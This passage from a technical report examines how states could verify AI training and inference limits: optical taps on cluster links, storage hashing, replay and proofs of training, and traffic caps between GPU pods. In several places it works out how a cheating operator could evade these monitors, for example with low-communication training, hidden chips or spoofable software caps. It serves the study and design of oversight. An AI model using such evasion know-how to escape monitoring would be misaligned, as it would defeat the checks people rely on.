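Taps inside the cluster would restore some of the detail that a large perimeter hides. Cankaya's note on taps works out a design for the links over which 256-GPU units combine their gradients. Each unit has 256 such links, and each link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction:

256 × 400 Gb/s × 2 = 204.8 Tb/s.

Nobody could store all of this. At full load, the links of one unit would carry about 2,200 petabytes a day, more than the 1,260 petabytes of chatbot output that Cankaya and colleagues expect from 100,000 GPUs in a year. Tapping only some of the links would leave the prover free to send secret gradients over the rest. Cankaya therefore proposes to tap every link but to record each one only a tiny fraction of the time. The procedure has four steps:

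1. Split. Technicians fuse a passive splitter into every link. It is a piece of glass that diverts 5 or 10 per cent of the light into a second fibre and lets the rest continue to its destination. It adds no delay, and the verifier cannot use it to tamper with the prover's training.
2. Select. The 256 diverted signals lead to an optical circuit switch, a device that steers light from one fibre into another without reading it. The switch connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. The prover cannot predict which link comes next.
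3. Capture. An FPGA timestamps and hashes the data and briefly stores small pieces of it. The prover's software labels every transfer with the job, the training step, the layer of the model and the type of data, so the tap does not have to work out what it has caught.
4. Replay. The auditing environment starts from a declared checkpoint, feeds in the declared training data, repeats the part of the computation named on the label and compares the result with the sample.

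The example records 0.01 per cent of the traffic, or about 20 gigabits per second, which a single FPGA can process. Training produces so much traffic that even this share would capture an average of about 200 megabytes from each exchange of gradients for a secret trillion-parameter model. Each piece of a gradient depends on every training example in its batch and on the weights at that moment, so it is practically unique. If the prover labelled a secret gradient as part of the declared run, a replay of that sample would expose the false label.

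Cankaya estimates that the equipment costs about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 per cent of the unit's $12 million price. The optical switch accounts for $10,000 to $15,000, which he extrapolates from the retail price of a smaller model, and the FPGA for $5,000. The rest covers amplification and small parts. The estimate assumes that each link runs over one fibre. Many links use several parallel fibres, which would require more splitters and a way to recombine the data. He lists this as an unresolved problem.

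Storing the samples could soon cost more than the sampling equipment. Unlike north-south traffic, traffic on the compute fabric is too large for the prover to archive, and a recomputed gradient will fail the hash check if a single bit differs. Cankaya suggests that the taps could store the samples, or that the prover could learn to reproduce its computations exactly, which he considers more speculative. At full load, the samples from one unit would fill about 220 terabytes a day. At €500 per 28-terabyte drive, that is about €4,000 a day, so the drives would cost more than the $25,000 of sampling equipment within a week unless auditors deleted most samples soon after checking them.

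Taps between units cannot detect a secret job that stays inside one unit, so to see more, the verifier has to place taps lower in the network. Within a unit, leaf switches connect the servers and spine switches connect the leaf switches. Cankaya considers the links between leaf and spine switches the lowest practical place for a tap in most data centres. He estimates that taps on the optical part of the compute fabric would add between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent to the cost of the data centre, depending on their level in the network.

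### Recording the storage fabric

Storage traffic is small enough for the taps to hash all of it. A unit's 128 storage ports of 200 gigabits per second could together carry 25.6 terabits per second, but they are idle most of the time. DeepSeek's documentation for its storage system shows peaks of about 40 gigabytes per second and an average of about 3. Cankaya assumes that an average unit uses 6 per cent of its storage bandwidth and provides for twice that, or about 3 terabits per second.

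This works only if several units share the tap's processors and do not all load data at full speed at the same time. He regards this as a minor scheduling rule, and the taps can verify that the operator follows it. Checkpoints need not cause a burst of traffic either. An operator that saves one every hundred steps can first copy it into local memory, then transfer it to storage during the next hundred steps.

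The necessary FPGAs cost $15,000 to $30,000 per unit and the optical receivers $20,000 to $30,000. Together they cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the unit's price, the range Cankaya gives in the main text of his note. If none of the storage links can take a splitter, new transceivers add almost $40,000 and raise the total to 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. An appendix to the note gives 0.6 to 0.75 per cent as the cost without new transceivers, but the component prices it lists add up to that range only when new transceivers are included.

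A prover that wanted to train a secret model would have to get its training data and checkpoints past the storage taps, unless it had stored everything inside the unit beforehand. The taps would not reveal extra use of a declared model, since its weights are already in memory. They also would not show whether a declared dataset was used only for the declared run. The gradients on the compute fabric are much more direct evidence of training but much harder to capture.

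### How much light a link can spare

An optical receiver needs a minimum amount of light to read a signal without errors. The fibre and its connectors lose some light on the way, and the total loss a link can tolerate is called its link budget. Engineers measure losses in decibels, which add up along the path. A link commonly has four connectors, which together lose about 1.4 decibels, or 28 per cent of the light. A splitter that diverts a tenth of the light weakens the main signal by up to another 0.8 decibels, because the splitter and its joints also lose some light.

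Cankaya calculates that links made of single-mode fibre, which has a very thin core and usually connects machines that are farther apart, can tolerate the light lost to a splitter. Inside a unit, operators often use multimode fibre, whose wider core works with cheaper lasers but leaves little light to spare. A splitter would work there only if it took no more than 5 per cent of the light and the cable ran directly between two machines, and no suitable amplifier exists for the diverted light. He therefore considers multimode links unsuitable for taps. The operator would have to convert one level of the network to single-mode fibre. For the compute fabric, this would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost of the data centre if planned from the start, or about 1 per cent as a retrofit. The industry is already moving to single-mode fibre.

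An optical budget that is sufficient on paper doesn't guarantee that every link will work once tapped. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres showing that received light varies widely between links, so a splitter would push some of the weakest below the minimum. Training depends on all the GPUs exchanging data, so even a brief interruption on one link can disrupt a job. He concludes that half a decibel of additional loss would measurably increase failures, and prefers splitters that divert only 5 per cent of the light.

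The copy of the signal is harder to read when the splitter diverts less light. With 10 per cent of the light, the best conventional receivers can read current 400-gigabit links with a modest margin if the transmitter is strong, but narrowly fail if it is weak. The next generation of links sends twice as many symbols per second, and the best receiver Cankaya found for that speed needs about three times as much light. Taps on those links would need amplifiers or more sensitive detectors.

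These results come from data sheets, laboratory records and calculations. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has since compared tap technologies, focusing on link budgets, reliability and latency. It is still investigating whether passive splitting works under realistic conditions at the speeds of AI networks, between 53 and 112 billion symbols per second. Cankaya's system overview treats this as an open question on which the whole second remedy depends. If passive splitting does not work at these speeds, the verifier may have to concentrate on north-south taps.

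### Links that a splitter cannot read

Copper is a more fundamental obstacle. A tap on optical fiber can split the light with a piece of glass, but a tap on a fast copper link has to receive the electrical signal, correct heavy distortion, turn it into bits and send it on. Cankaya describes two designs. The first adds a monitoring output to the switches that connect the accelerators, where the data already exists as bits. This would not slow the traffic, but only the maker of the switch could do it. The second adds an output to retimers, chips that clean up and resend electrical signals. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each time a signal passes through one. He expects either design to be at least a year from production.

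Retimers may also make the problem worse by letting copper reach farther, which would move more traffic to links that optical splitters cannot tap. Gazettabyte's *Adtran breaks the 1W barrier with 800G linear pluggable optics* reports that copper connections at 224 gigabits per second can span only about half a rack, and that Credo offers a new retimer chip for them. Nvidia already joins 72 GPUs with copper in one rack and plans a system with 576. Cankaya expects this trend to make north-south and storage taps more important.

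Google's TPU pods use fibre but are almost as difficult to tap. Light travels in both directions through the same strand at the same wavelength, and the parts that separate the two directions absorb some of it. The optical switches that Google uses to rearrange its pods take up much of the remaining loss budget. Google could install ordinary links with a separate strand for each direction, but would then need twice as many optical switches. Without taps inside the pod, a verifier would have to rely on north-south and storage records for a group of more than 9,000 chips.

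Encryption may become a bigger problem than it is today. According to Cankaya, accelerators from Google, Amazon, AMD and several smaller companies do not encrypt the links between chips. But Nvidia plans to extend trusted execution environments across its processors and the links between them, which could leave the operator with no keys to give the auditors.

The parties could then require the operator to leave the tapped links unencrypted. They could also use active taps that decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but these would add delay to the links that tolerate it least. Running the checks inside the trusted environments would avoid both measures, but each state would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

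### Parts and order of installation

Cankaya proposes to install the taps in stages. North-south taps come first because they are cheap and need only common parts. Storage taps would follow, taking months if the need was urgent and about a year otherwise. Taps on the compute fabric would take several years, mainly because of the supply of optical circuit switches and single-mode transceivers.

His estimate of how many parts a global agreement would need is inconsistent. It starts from Epoch AI's figure for the world's stock of AI accelerators, which is equivalent to about 15 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. That makes 58,600 units of 256 GPUs each. But the totals he lists, such as 390,600 optical circuit switches, are for a stock of 100 million, which Epoch expects by 2027. The totals in the table are recalculated from his parts list.

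| Component | Need for 15 million H100 equivalents | Need for 100 million | Production or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical circuit switches | 58,600 | 390,600 | About 10,000 made in 2023; over 50,000 a year forecast for 2029 |
| Splitters for the compute fabric | 15 million | 100 million | China Mobile alone: about 200 million over 2025–2027 |
| Transceivers, if the compute fabric needs a retrofit | 30 million | 200 million | About 71 million of the fastest types forecast for 2026 |
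| FPGAs for both fabrics | 230,000–410,000 | 1.6–2.7 million | Uncertain, perhaps a few million a year |

The correction makes the plan look more feasible, but the switches are still scarce. The 15 million H100 equivalents would need almost six times as many switches as manufacturers made in 2023. At the production rate forecast for 2029, making that many would take more than a year, even if manufacturers sold to nobody else. Cankaya thinks low demand has limited production more than any physical constraint has, and notes that one market research firm has raised its 2029 sales forecast by about 40 per cent.

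The real need could also be smaller. A new accelerator may count as several H100s, but its network connections are not proportionally faster, so the same computing power needs fewer tapped links. An agreement could also restrict training to certain clusters. Inference pods cut off from each other exchange no gradients and need no optical sampling. If a tenth of the 15 million were allowed to train, about 5,900 switches would be enough.

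Cankaya recommends retrofitting taps only for inference in the first demonstration, and practical work has also started with inference. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs, using a method that other researchers developed for checking inference. *Fides*, an open-source test system for a tap that hashes packets, is also limited to inference. *Fides* also relays Amodo's assessment of 17 engineering tasks that taps and recomputation require under "AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal for how the United States and China could slow AI development. Amodo rated four tasks as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. None of these projects has yet tested whether taps can keep up with gradient traffic, which is harder.

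### Methods for checking a training run

Samples from the compute fabric are useful only if an auditor can compare them with the declared run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography for AI, explains that this is harder than checking inference because training takes a long time, often involves random choices and carries its state from step to step. An auditor therefore needs to know the exact weights at the point where a replay begins.

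*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares methods of verification. An auditor can replay the steps between two saved checkpoints, which takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance. Several providers can perform the same computation and let a referee settle any disagreement, which works if at least one provider is honest. Trusted hardware is fast but requires confidence in its maker, which rival states lack. Rival states are also unlikely to give their code and data to outside providers. That leaves replay in a jointly guarded auditing environment or a cryptographic proof.

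Replay works best if the same calculation always gives exactly the same result, and in training it often doesn't. GPUs round after every addition, so the total depends on the order in which they add the numbers, and this order can vary with timing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that fixed settings remove the variation with an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. Tensor parallelism, which splits single layers of a model among the GPUs of a server, is harder to make reproducible. The settings that do so reduce bandwidth for large transfers by 64 to 89 per cent, and the researchers propose writing new software for this case.

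A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody performed a computation correctly without revealing the secret data in it. Existing proofs of training are extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network tiny by current standards. Xia and colleagues list a system for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters that takes two to four minutes per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. That system covers only a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Neither system comes close to handling a frontier run with millions of steps.

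Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 for proving random samples of a run and keeping the heavy calculation outside the proof. Their design covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. Before pre-training starts, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. The fingerprint uses Merkle trees, which are nested hashes that let someone check a single item without seeing the others. The developer then proves, on examples the auditor picks at random, that the hardware carries out the declared procedure.

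During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and taps hash the traffic between servers. The taps are essential because all the other records come from the developer, who could otherwise invent consistent records of computations that never happened. The auditor picks a step at random, and the developer repeats it from saved weights. A small public program then proves that selected values satisfy the declared arithmetic and match the hashes from both the developer and the taps. The proof can also include a running total of operations, so the developer can show that training has stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the model's design.

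The program checks 4,605 random entries of each challenged result. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, that chance rises to about 63 per cent. These figures do not show whether anyone could gain from such small changes.

For a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers estimate an overhead of 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Baker and colleagues had cited an estimate about 100,000 times higher for zero-knowledge proofs of training. The researchers extrapolated most of their figure from the overhead of reproducible arithmetic in the test on eight GPUs. The 0.5 to 1.5 per cent they include for hashing assumes better software than the version they describe, which adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent.

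The estimate also leaves out the taps, which would have to hash all the traffic between servers, not just one ten-thousandth of it. At 400 gigabits per second per FPGA, hashing the 204.8 terabits per second between units alone would take 512 FPGAs per unit. At $5,000 each, they would cost about $2.6 million, more than a fifth of the price of the unit. Random sampling would be cheaper but would require changing the protocol, which relies on the taps having a hash for any message the auditor might challenge.

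Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could exist within about three years, compared with six to ten for special verification chips. They list 13 open problems, including building a tap that is fast enough and reliably matching network packets to the data they carry. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. They say nobody has demonstrated this. The fine-tuning system mentioned above proves backpropagation in much larger models, but with whole-number approximations, so the unsolved part is presumably a proof for the arithmetic that GPUs use.

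The design also omits much of current practice. It does not cover traffic inside a server, training across several data centres, or reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good answers. It also does not cover mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for each token. The researchers expect to add these cases without starting over, but until they do, a developer could avoid the proof by choosing a common architecture.

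### Auditing finished models in the meantime

A verifier can examine a finished model even though nobody can verify the whole training run that produced it. For example, Cankaya envisages a list of approved models, which might admit a model only after it passed a set of tests, even for use inside the company. Monitored inference perimeters could then help reveal the use of unlisted models. Monitoring can therefore start with inference without leaving training entirely unregulated.

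Such an audit need not reveal the weights. In the method of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot adjust the model to the test. The developer then runs the model on the texts and supplies a zero-knowledge proof of the score, which might measure how well the model predicts text or how it responds to dangerous requests. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. For texts of 512 tokens, proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These times cover the models' main operations, measured separately, and the largest model was far smaller than frontier models.

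A good score on selected texts does not rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The test also does not check how the developer trained the model, so a model trained with ten times the permitted computing power could pass. Audits of finished models therefore suit agreements about which models states may use. If an agreement limits training, the audit can happen only after any violation, and only if the developer submits the model.

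## Limiting the traffic between pods instead of reading it

A verifier that only wants to permit inference and prevent large training runs may not need to read any traffic. Pods that train a model together exchange far more data than pods that serve a finished one, so the parties could cap the rate at which data crosses each pod's boundary, which researchers call an interconnect limit. If they choose the cap well, a training run spread over many pods becomes too slow to be worthwhile, while customers notice no difference.

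Interconnect limits are an alternative to taps and replay. The verifier checks that the limiting device is in place and working but learns nothing about the operator's prompts, weights or code, and the operator can encrypt everything that passes through the device. The parties need no hashes, archive or auditing environment. The limits also slow forbidden training as it happens, whereas replay can only reveal it afterwards.

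### From the Fixed Set to a one-megabit limit

Kulp and colleagues described the Fixed Set, a small closed group of chips, as a feature of newly made hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (November 2024), adapts the idea to chips already in use. It proposes network equipment with a physical switch that lets a pod communicate at either the standard 400 gigabits per second or about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and security cameras would check the switch's position, so the verifier would need access to the building.

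They derive the limit from Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B. If pods of 128 GPUs combined their gradients after every training step, each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. Inference needs far less. Meta's test setup of 16 GPUs processed about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second, which corresponds to 40,000 for 128 GPUs, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary:

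40,000 × 17 bits = 680,000 bits per second = 85 kilobytes per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Scher and Thiergart then assume that a cheater compresses the gradients 100-fold and exchanges them once every 100 steps, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes per second. A cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would still slow this run about 100-fold and leave enough bandwidth for inference.

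But at the speeds DeepSeek has published for its own service, 128 GPUs would generate about 190,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits each, that is 3.3 megabits per second, more than three times the cap. Chatbots also wrap each token in a standard message, which would bring the same output to about 385 megabits per second, so the operator would have to add these messages outside the pod. Scher and Thiergart call their limit illustrative and expect that compression could reduce a token to less than one bit.

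Under this cap, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. The operator would have to set the switch to high speed periodically, for example every 48 hours, and the verifier would need some assurance that only an approved model enters the pod during that time. Hidden connections are also a greater danger when the official one is so slow. A link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for some forms of distributed training, so each pod might need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

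The limit is less convincing against pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes activations to the pod that holds the next ones. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods and a model that represents each token by 5,000 numbers of 16 bits as it passes between layers:

1,000,000 bits per second ÷ (5,000 × 16 bits) = 12.5 tokens per second.

Even with 100-fold compression, training would run at only 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's. However, the model in the example is 128 times as deep as Llama, so it would train more slowly on any network. If it also had 128 times as many parameters, the same GPUs could process only about 20,000 tokens per second without a cap. The cap would then make the compressed run about 16 times slower.

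Limits in the network equipment have the advantage that the parties can lift them if they later agree that large training runs are safe, but a state that leaves the agreement can remove them just as easily.

### A trial on four GPUs

Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin tested interconnect limits on real hardware for *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, published in July 2026. Scher supervised the project for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The test used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, joined by one 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds.

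| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Training of Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo | Occasional bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Text generation with Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation with Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation with Wan 2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long pauses between bursts |

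DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training) lets each server train its own copy of the model for many steps before the servers average the changes. In this test they averaged every 500 steps, which reduced the run's total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The bursts of traffic from averaging were still easy to distinguish from inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 megabyte per second, or an alarm when more than 2 gigabytes cross the link in an hour.

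They measured how much traffic each workload produced, not how much a cap slowed it down. They write that the cap would keep forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time, but they give no slowdown factor for training or inference. As a rough estimate from their totals, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take about 1.4 hours to send at 2 gigabytes per second and almost four months at 1 megabyte per second, a slowdown of about 2,000-fold. DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours at the lower speed. If that run would otherwise also have lasted 1.4 hours, the cap would slow it only about 20-fold.

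The inference results are encouraging for the few GPUs in the test, but the cap may be too low for a real pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 could need about 1.4 megabytes per second for text alone. They would let a prover with unusual needs negotiate a higher limit.

Their software would take a few person-weeks to deploy, but it runs on the prover's machines, so the prover can make it report anything. They call it "trivially spoofable" and see it as a way to build confidence within one country. If the prover were a rival state, the limit would have to be in hardware that the prover cannot alter without being detected.

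Amodo has built a prototype closer to this. It uses data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors, to limit bandwidth at the server tray, the drawer in a rack that holds one server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard its success as evidence that interconnect limits are viable, but they report no measured speeds or slowdowns from it. A limit at the tray can enclose fewer chips than a limit around a pod. But in racks where copper links join the GPUs of different trays directly, the DPUs do not control those links, so the smallest group the limit can isolate is the whole rack.

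### Random routing and Lucid Computing's estimate

A higher cap would leave room for images and ordinary message formats, but something else would then have to obstruct training. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines a cap of 1 gigabit per second with limits on pod size and a router that sends each request to a random pod. The company is developing a proof of concept, but when it published the design, it had not built the system or let anyone try to defeat it.

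A pod may contain only the machines, memory and storage needed to serve the largest permitted model with reasonable efficiency. In Lucid's example, that model has 6 trillion parameters, the company's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. At one byte per parameter, its weights occupy 6 terabytes. The fastest memory in a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs holds 13.5 terabytes, which leaves enough space for the KV cache.

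Training takes more memory than inference because it also has to store gradients and running statistics for each weight. Lucid assumes 8 bytes per parameter, which is low by current standards. Training a model ten times the permitted size would then take 480 terabytes, which is the fastest memory of about 36 pods combined. The pods would have to pass activations to each other throughout the training run.

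The router is there to make this exchange impractical. A pod can receive data only through the router, and the sender cannot choose the destination. If a message is useful to only one pod in 36, the sender has to transmit it 36 times on average before it reaches a pod that can use it. Each failed attempt also uses up some of the receiving pod's capped bandwidth. Lucid derives a lower bound for the resulting slowdown:

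slowdown ≥ *T* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* ÷ (*f* × *β*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens that a pod could process per second without restrictions (12,000), and *S* is the number of pods that share the model. Each token's activations pass between neighbouring pods on the way through the model, and the corresponding gradients pass back, which makes 2(*S* − 1) transfers of *b* bytes each. The share of pods that can use a given message is *f*, and the cap is *β* (125 megabytes per second). If the pods also use their slower memory, 16 of them are enough to hold the model. With about 32 kilobytes per transfer, the result is

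12,000 × 30 × 32,768 × 16 ÷ 125,000,000 ≈ 1,500.

Compressing the activations fourfold reduces this to about 370, which is the basis for Lucid's claim that covert training would be at least 350 times less efficient. Using only the fastest memory and no compression raises the factor to about 7,800. Lucid's central estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000. These figures come from Lucid itself, which states that an AI research tool generated the appendix containing the calculation. The upper range also assumes a cheater who does not compress activations, so it does not predict what a competent cheater would achieve.

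Other assumptions favour the cheater, including perfect overlap of communication and computation, no hardware failures and free computing outside the pods. Lucid calculates that a slowdown of about 370 times would turn a run of 69 million GPU-hours into one of 26 billion. Even with 720,000 GPUs, the run would take about four years and cost $50 billion to $100 billion in lost use of the hardware.

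The lower bound depends heavily on who assigns pods to routers. If the operator did, the slowdown would fall to a factor of between 90 and 220, or about 25 with compression. Lucid would therefore have auditors assign pods to routers at random and repeat the assignment periodically. Two further techniques, neither proven at this scale, could reduce the bound to about 140. Raising the cap tenfold would divide every result by ten.

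Developers would have to accept other restrictions besides the limit on traffic. A pod could no longer search the web or run code for a user itself. It would send a request to outside software, which would do the work and return the result as a new prompt. Random routing would also send most follow-up questions to a pod that doesn't hold the conversation's KV cache, so that pod would have to process the whole conversation again. Lucid Computing allows for the extra traffic, but it gives no figure for the effect on inference speed and says more research is needed.

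### Training that rarely communicates

Interconnect limits work only if training needs far more communication than inference, and researchers have been reducing that need so they can train models over ordinary internet connections. As Scher and Thiergart recount, the original DiLoCo experiments matched ordinary training on a model with 150 million parameters while exchanging updates only every 500 steps. At 1.1 billion parameters, another team found slightly worse results when exchanging updates every 125 steps and a larger drop in performance at every 500.

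Covenant-72B, a later run, has 72 billion parameters, whereas Lucid's appendix gives about 10 billion for the largest public run of this kind. Its developers trained 20 copies of the model with SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo. The copies exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold compared with 32-bit numbers. This reduces traffic by a factor of about 2,200 compared with sending 16-bit gradients after every step. Scher and Thiergart assumed a larger reduction, 10,000-fold, when they set their limit.

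The same ratios show how much the choice of cap matters. If a developer applied them to a trillion-parameter model with 10-second training steps, each pod would compute for five minutes and then send an update of about 27 gigabytes.

| Proposal | Cap per direction | Time to send one update | Slowdown from sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 125 KB/s | 2.5 days | About 730 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | 7.6 hours | About 90 |
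| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | 3.7 minutes | None, if pods compute while sending |

This is only arithmetic, and nobody has shown that such methods work for frontier models with thousands of copies. Receiving the combined update could also take longer than sending one, because it is less sparse. But the result reveals a gap in Lucid's design. At 8 bytes per parameter, a model of this size fits into a single pod, so the pods do not need to exchange activations. Lucid limits its estimate to models larger than those the pods are meant to serve. It adds that the router and the cap would still stop smaller runs from using many pods efficiently, but it gives no calculation for this, and by the figures above, the cap alone would not stop them.

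Low-communication training also affects the hardware outside any perimeter. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a draft treaty under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 GPUs. The draft treats separate machines as one cluster if they exchange more than 25 gigabits per second. It also forbids spreading one training run over many unregistered clusters, but such a run would be hard to detect if the clusters communicated slowly. In MIRI's simulations, which extrapolate from published experiments, a secret frontier-scale run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites if states also had to register clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory.

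Whistleblowers, inspectors and intelligence agencies would also have many chances to discover a run spread across tens of thousands of sites, so MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a run could stay secret. This conclusion depends on the other methods of detection, and the simulator covers training at scales nobody has yet attempted.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder case for interconnect limits than pre-training. Much of the computing power goes into rollouts, the attempts at a task from which the developer picks the answers to reward. Producing rollouts is ordinary inference, so the traffic leaving a pod looks the same as answers to a customer.

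The developer sometimes needs to send updated weights to the pods, and a cap slows this down. Sending a trillion one-byte weights would take about 93 days at 125 kilobytes per second, 12 days at 1 megabyte per second and 2.2 hours at 125 megabytes per second. Smaller or compressed updates would take less time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limit would stop reinforcement learning or LoRA, a method that trains only a small addition to a model and therefore produces less traffic.

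Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives a more pessimistic assessment. Clymer would cap text-only inference at about 100 kilobytes per second for each rack. He bases this on Google's total use, which he estimates at 20 kilobytes per second of input per rack. But because so much of reinforcement learning is inference, he argues that restricting communication might hardly slow it, especially if a state had hidden about 5 per cent of its chips. He would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if the verifier could also do at least one of the following:

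- account for more than 95 per cent of the computation or memory in the monitored servers,
- erase the servers' memory every few minutes, or
- recompute outputs so accurately that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic could carry hidden data.

He originally considered it an open question whether anyone could develop such measures quickly, but in a later addition he says it is feasible and expects some prototypes within months. He thinks checks on memory and recomputation are the most likely to work. Lucid Computing also leaves reinforcement learning inside a pod to a second phase, in which auditors would recompute outputs. For reinforcement learning, then, even people who favour quick restrictions on communication need some of the checks that a simple cap was supposed to avoid.

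### Images, video and other heavy traffic

A cap that suits text can obstruct legitimate services that handle images. In the MIRI experiments, image generation stayed below 1 megabyte per second on a cluster of only four GPUs. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, 128 such GPUs would produce peaks of more than 20 megabytes per second. Cankaya's estimate for image generation is higher, at about 1.1 gigabits per second before compression when scaled down to a rack of 72 GPUs, which slightly exceeds Lucid's cap.

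Generating video caused less trouble in the experiments because each clip took so much computation. But a model that watches a camera or a computer screen receives a great deal of data for every word it writes, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only short written descriptions as prompts for video. Lucid estimates that a fully used rack would take in 5 or 6 megabytes per second for text and 30 to 60 for requests with many images. Its cap allows at least twice the image rate, but the company does not calculate how much data continuous video would require.

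Proponents answer that the cap can be adapted to the declared work. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, so a pod that analyses video could receive data quickly but still send very little. Much of the obstacle to pre-training would remain, since pods that train together have to send updates as well as receive them. Separate limits would hinder reinforcement learning less, because new weights travel into the pod.

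Adapted limits also complicate the verifier's job. A prover that declares a video service gets a higher limit than one that declares a chatbot, so the verifier needs a way to check the declaration. It cannot tell from the size of the data stream alone whether the stream is video.

### Which rules a cap can check

Cankaya's objection to aggregate measures also applies to caps, because the amount of data that crossed a boundary does not show which model ran or what somebody used it for. Sarbakysh and Moskvin agree that their method cannot distinguish between inference on two different models. So they disagree with Cankaya about which rules states should try to verify first.

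| Rule | Interconnect limit | Recorded traffic with replay |
|---|---|---|
| No new models above a certain size | Slows training that needs many pods | Can expose forbidden training if taps capture its internal traffic or its results |
| No use of models above a certain size | Works if the pods are too small to run them efficiently | Replay shows which model produced a sampled answer |
| Use of approved models only | No evidence | Replay shows which model produced a sampled answer |
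| No blacklisted uses, such as covert influence campaigns | No evidence | Auditors can examine sampled prompts and answers |
| Models' written reasoning stays readable | No evidence | Auditors can examine sampled reasoning |

The rule on the use of large models follows from a suggestion by Scher and Thiergart. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100 GPUs. An operator whose pods contained only four H100s could therefore argue that it was not running models of that size, at least not efficiently.

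The case for starting with a cap is that it requires less new technology than replay. Lucid Computing accepts that taps with recomputation can give stronger guarantees, and presents its own design as a first phase toward that approach. Clymer argues that stricter limits could be worthwhile even if they only delayed training by a year, because governments could use that year to develop more robust methods, such as security features built into the chips. He makes an exception for a period when AI systems are rapidly inventing better training methods, because the limits might then have little effect.

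How much time a cap on traffic between pods saves depends on the opponent. A software cap takes a few weeks to install, but the prover can falsify it. A cap for rival states needs inspected servers, guarded cables and limiting devices that both sides accept, and taps would need much of this too. The cap mainly saves the time needed to develop replay and the auditing environment.

The parties could also use both methods on the same link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider interconnect limits compatible with other forms of monitoring, and an inline device such as Cankaya's active warden, which already re-times every packet, could presumably enforce a cap too. The cap would limit large training runs across many pods from the first day, while the recorded traffic would become useful for rules about models and their uses once auditors could replay it.

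## Checking without a chip that both sides trust

Taps, replay and traffic caps all depend on devices that handle the prover's data and report to the verifier. Each party has good reason to reject a device that the other made. The prover could build a tap that hashes invented traffic or leaves out the traffic of a secret job, and the verifier could build one that sends out prompts or pieces of a model along with the hashes. The auditing cluster worries the prover even more, because it has to open and read the records.

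A device that both parties trusted would solve the problem, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can make one. Some want to put verification hardware on or next to each AI chip and make it trustworthy enough for rival states. Others want each party to use its own hardware and monitor everything the other party's hardware sends.

### Building the check into the chip

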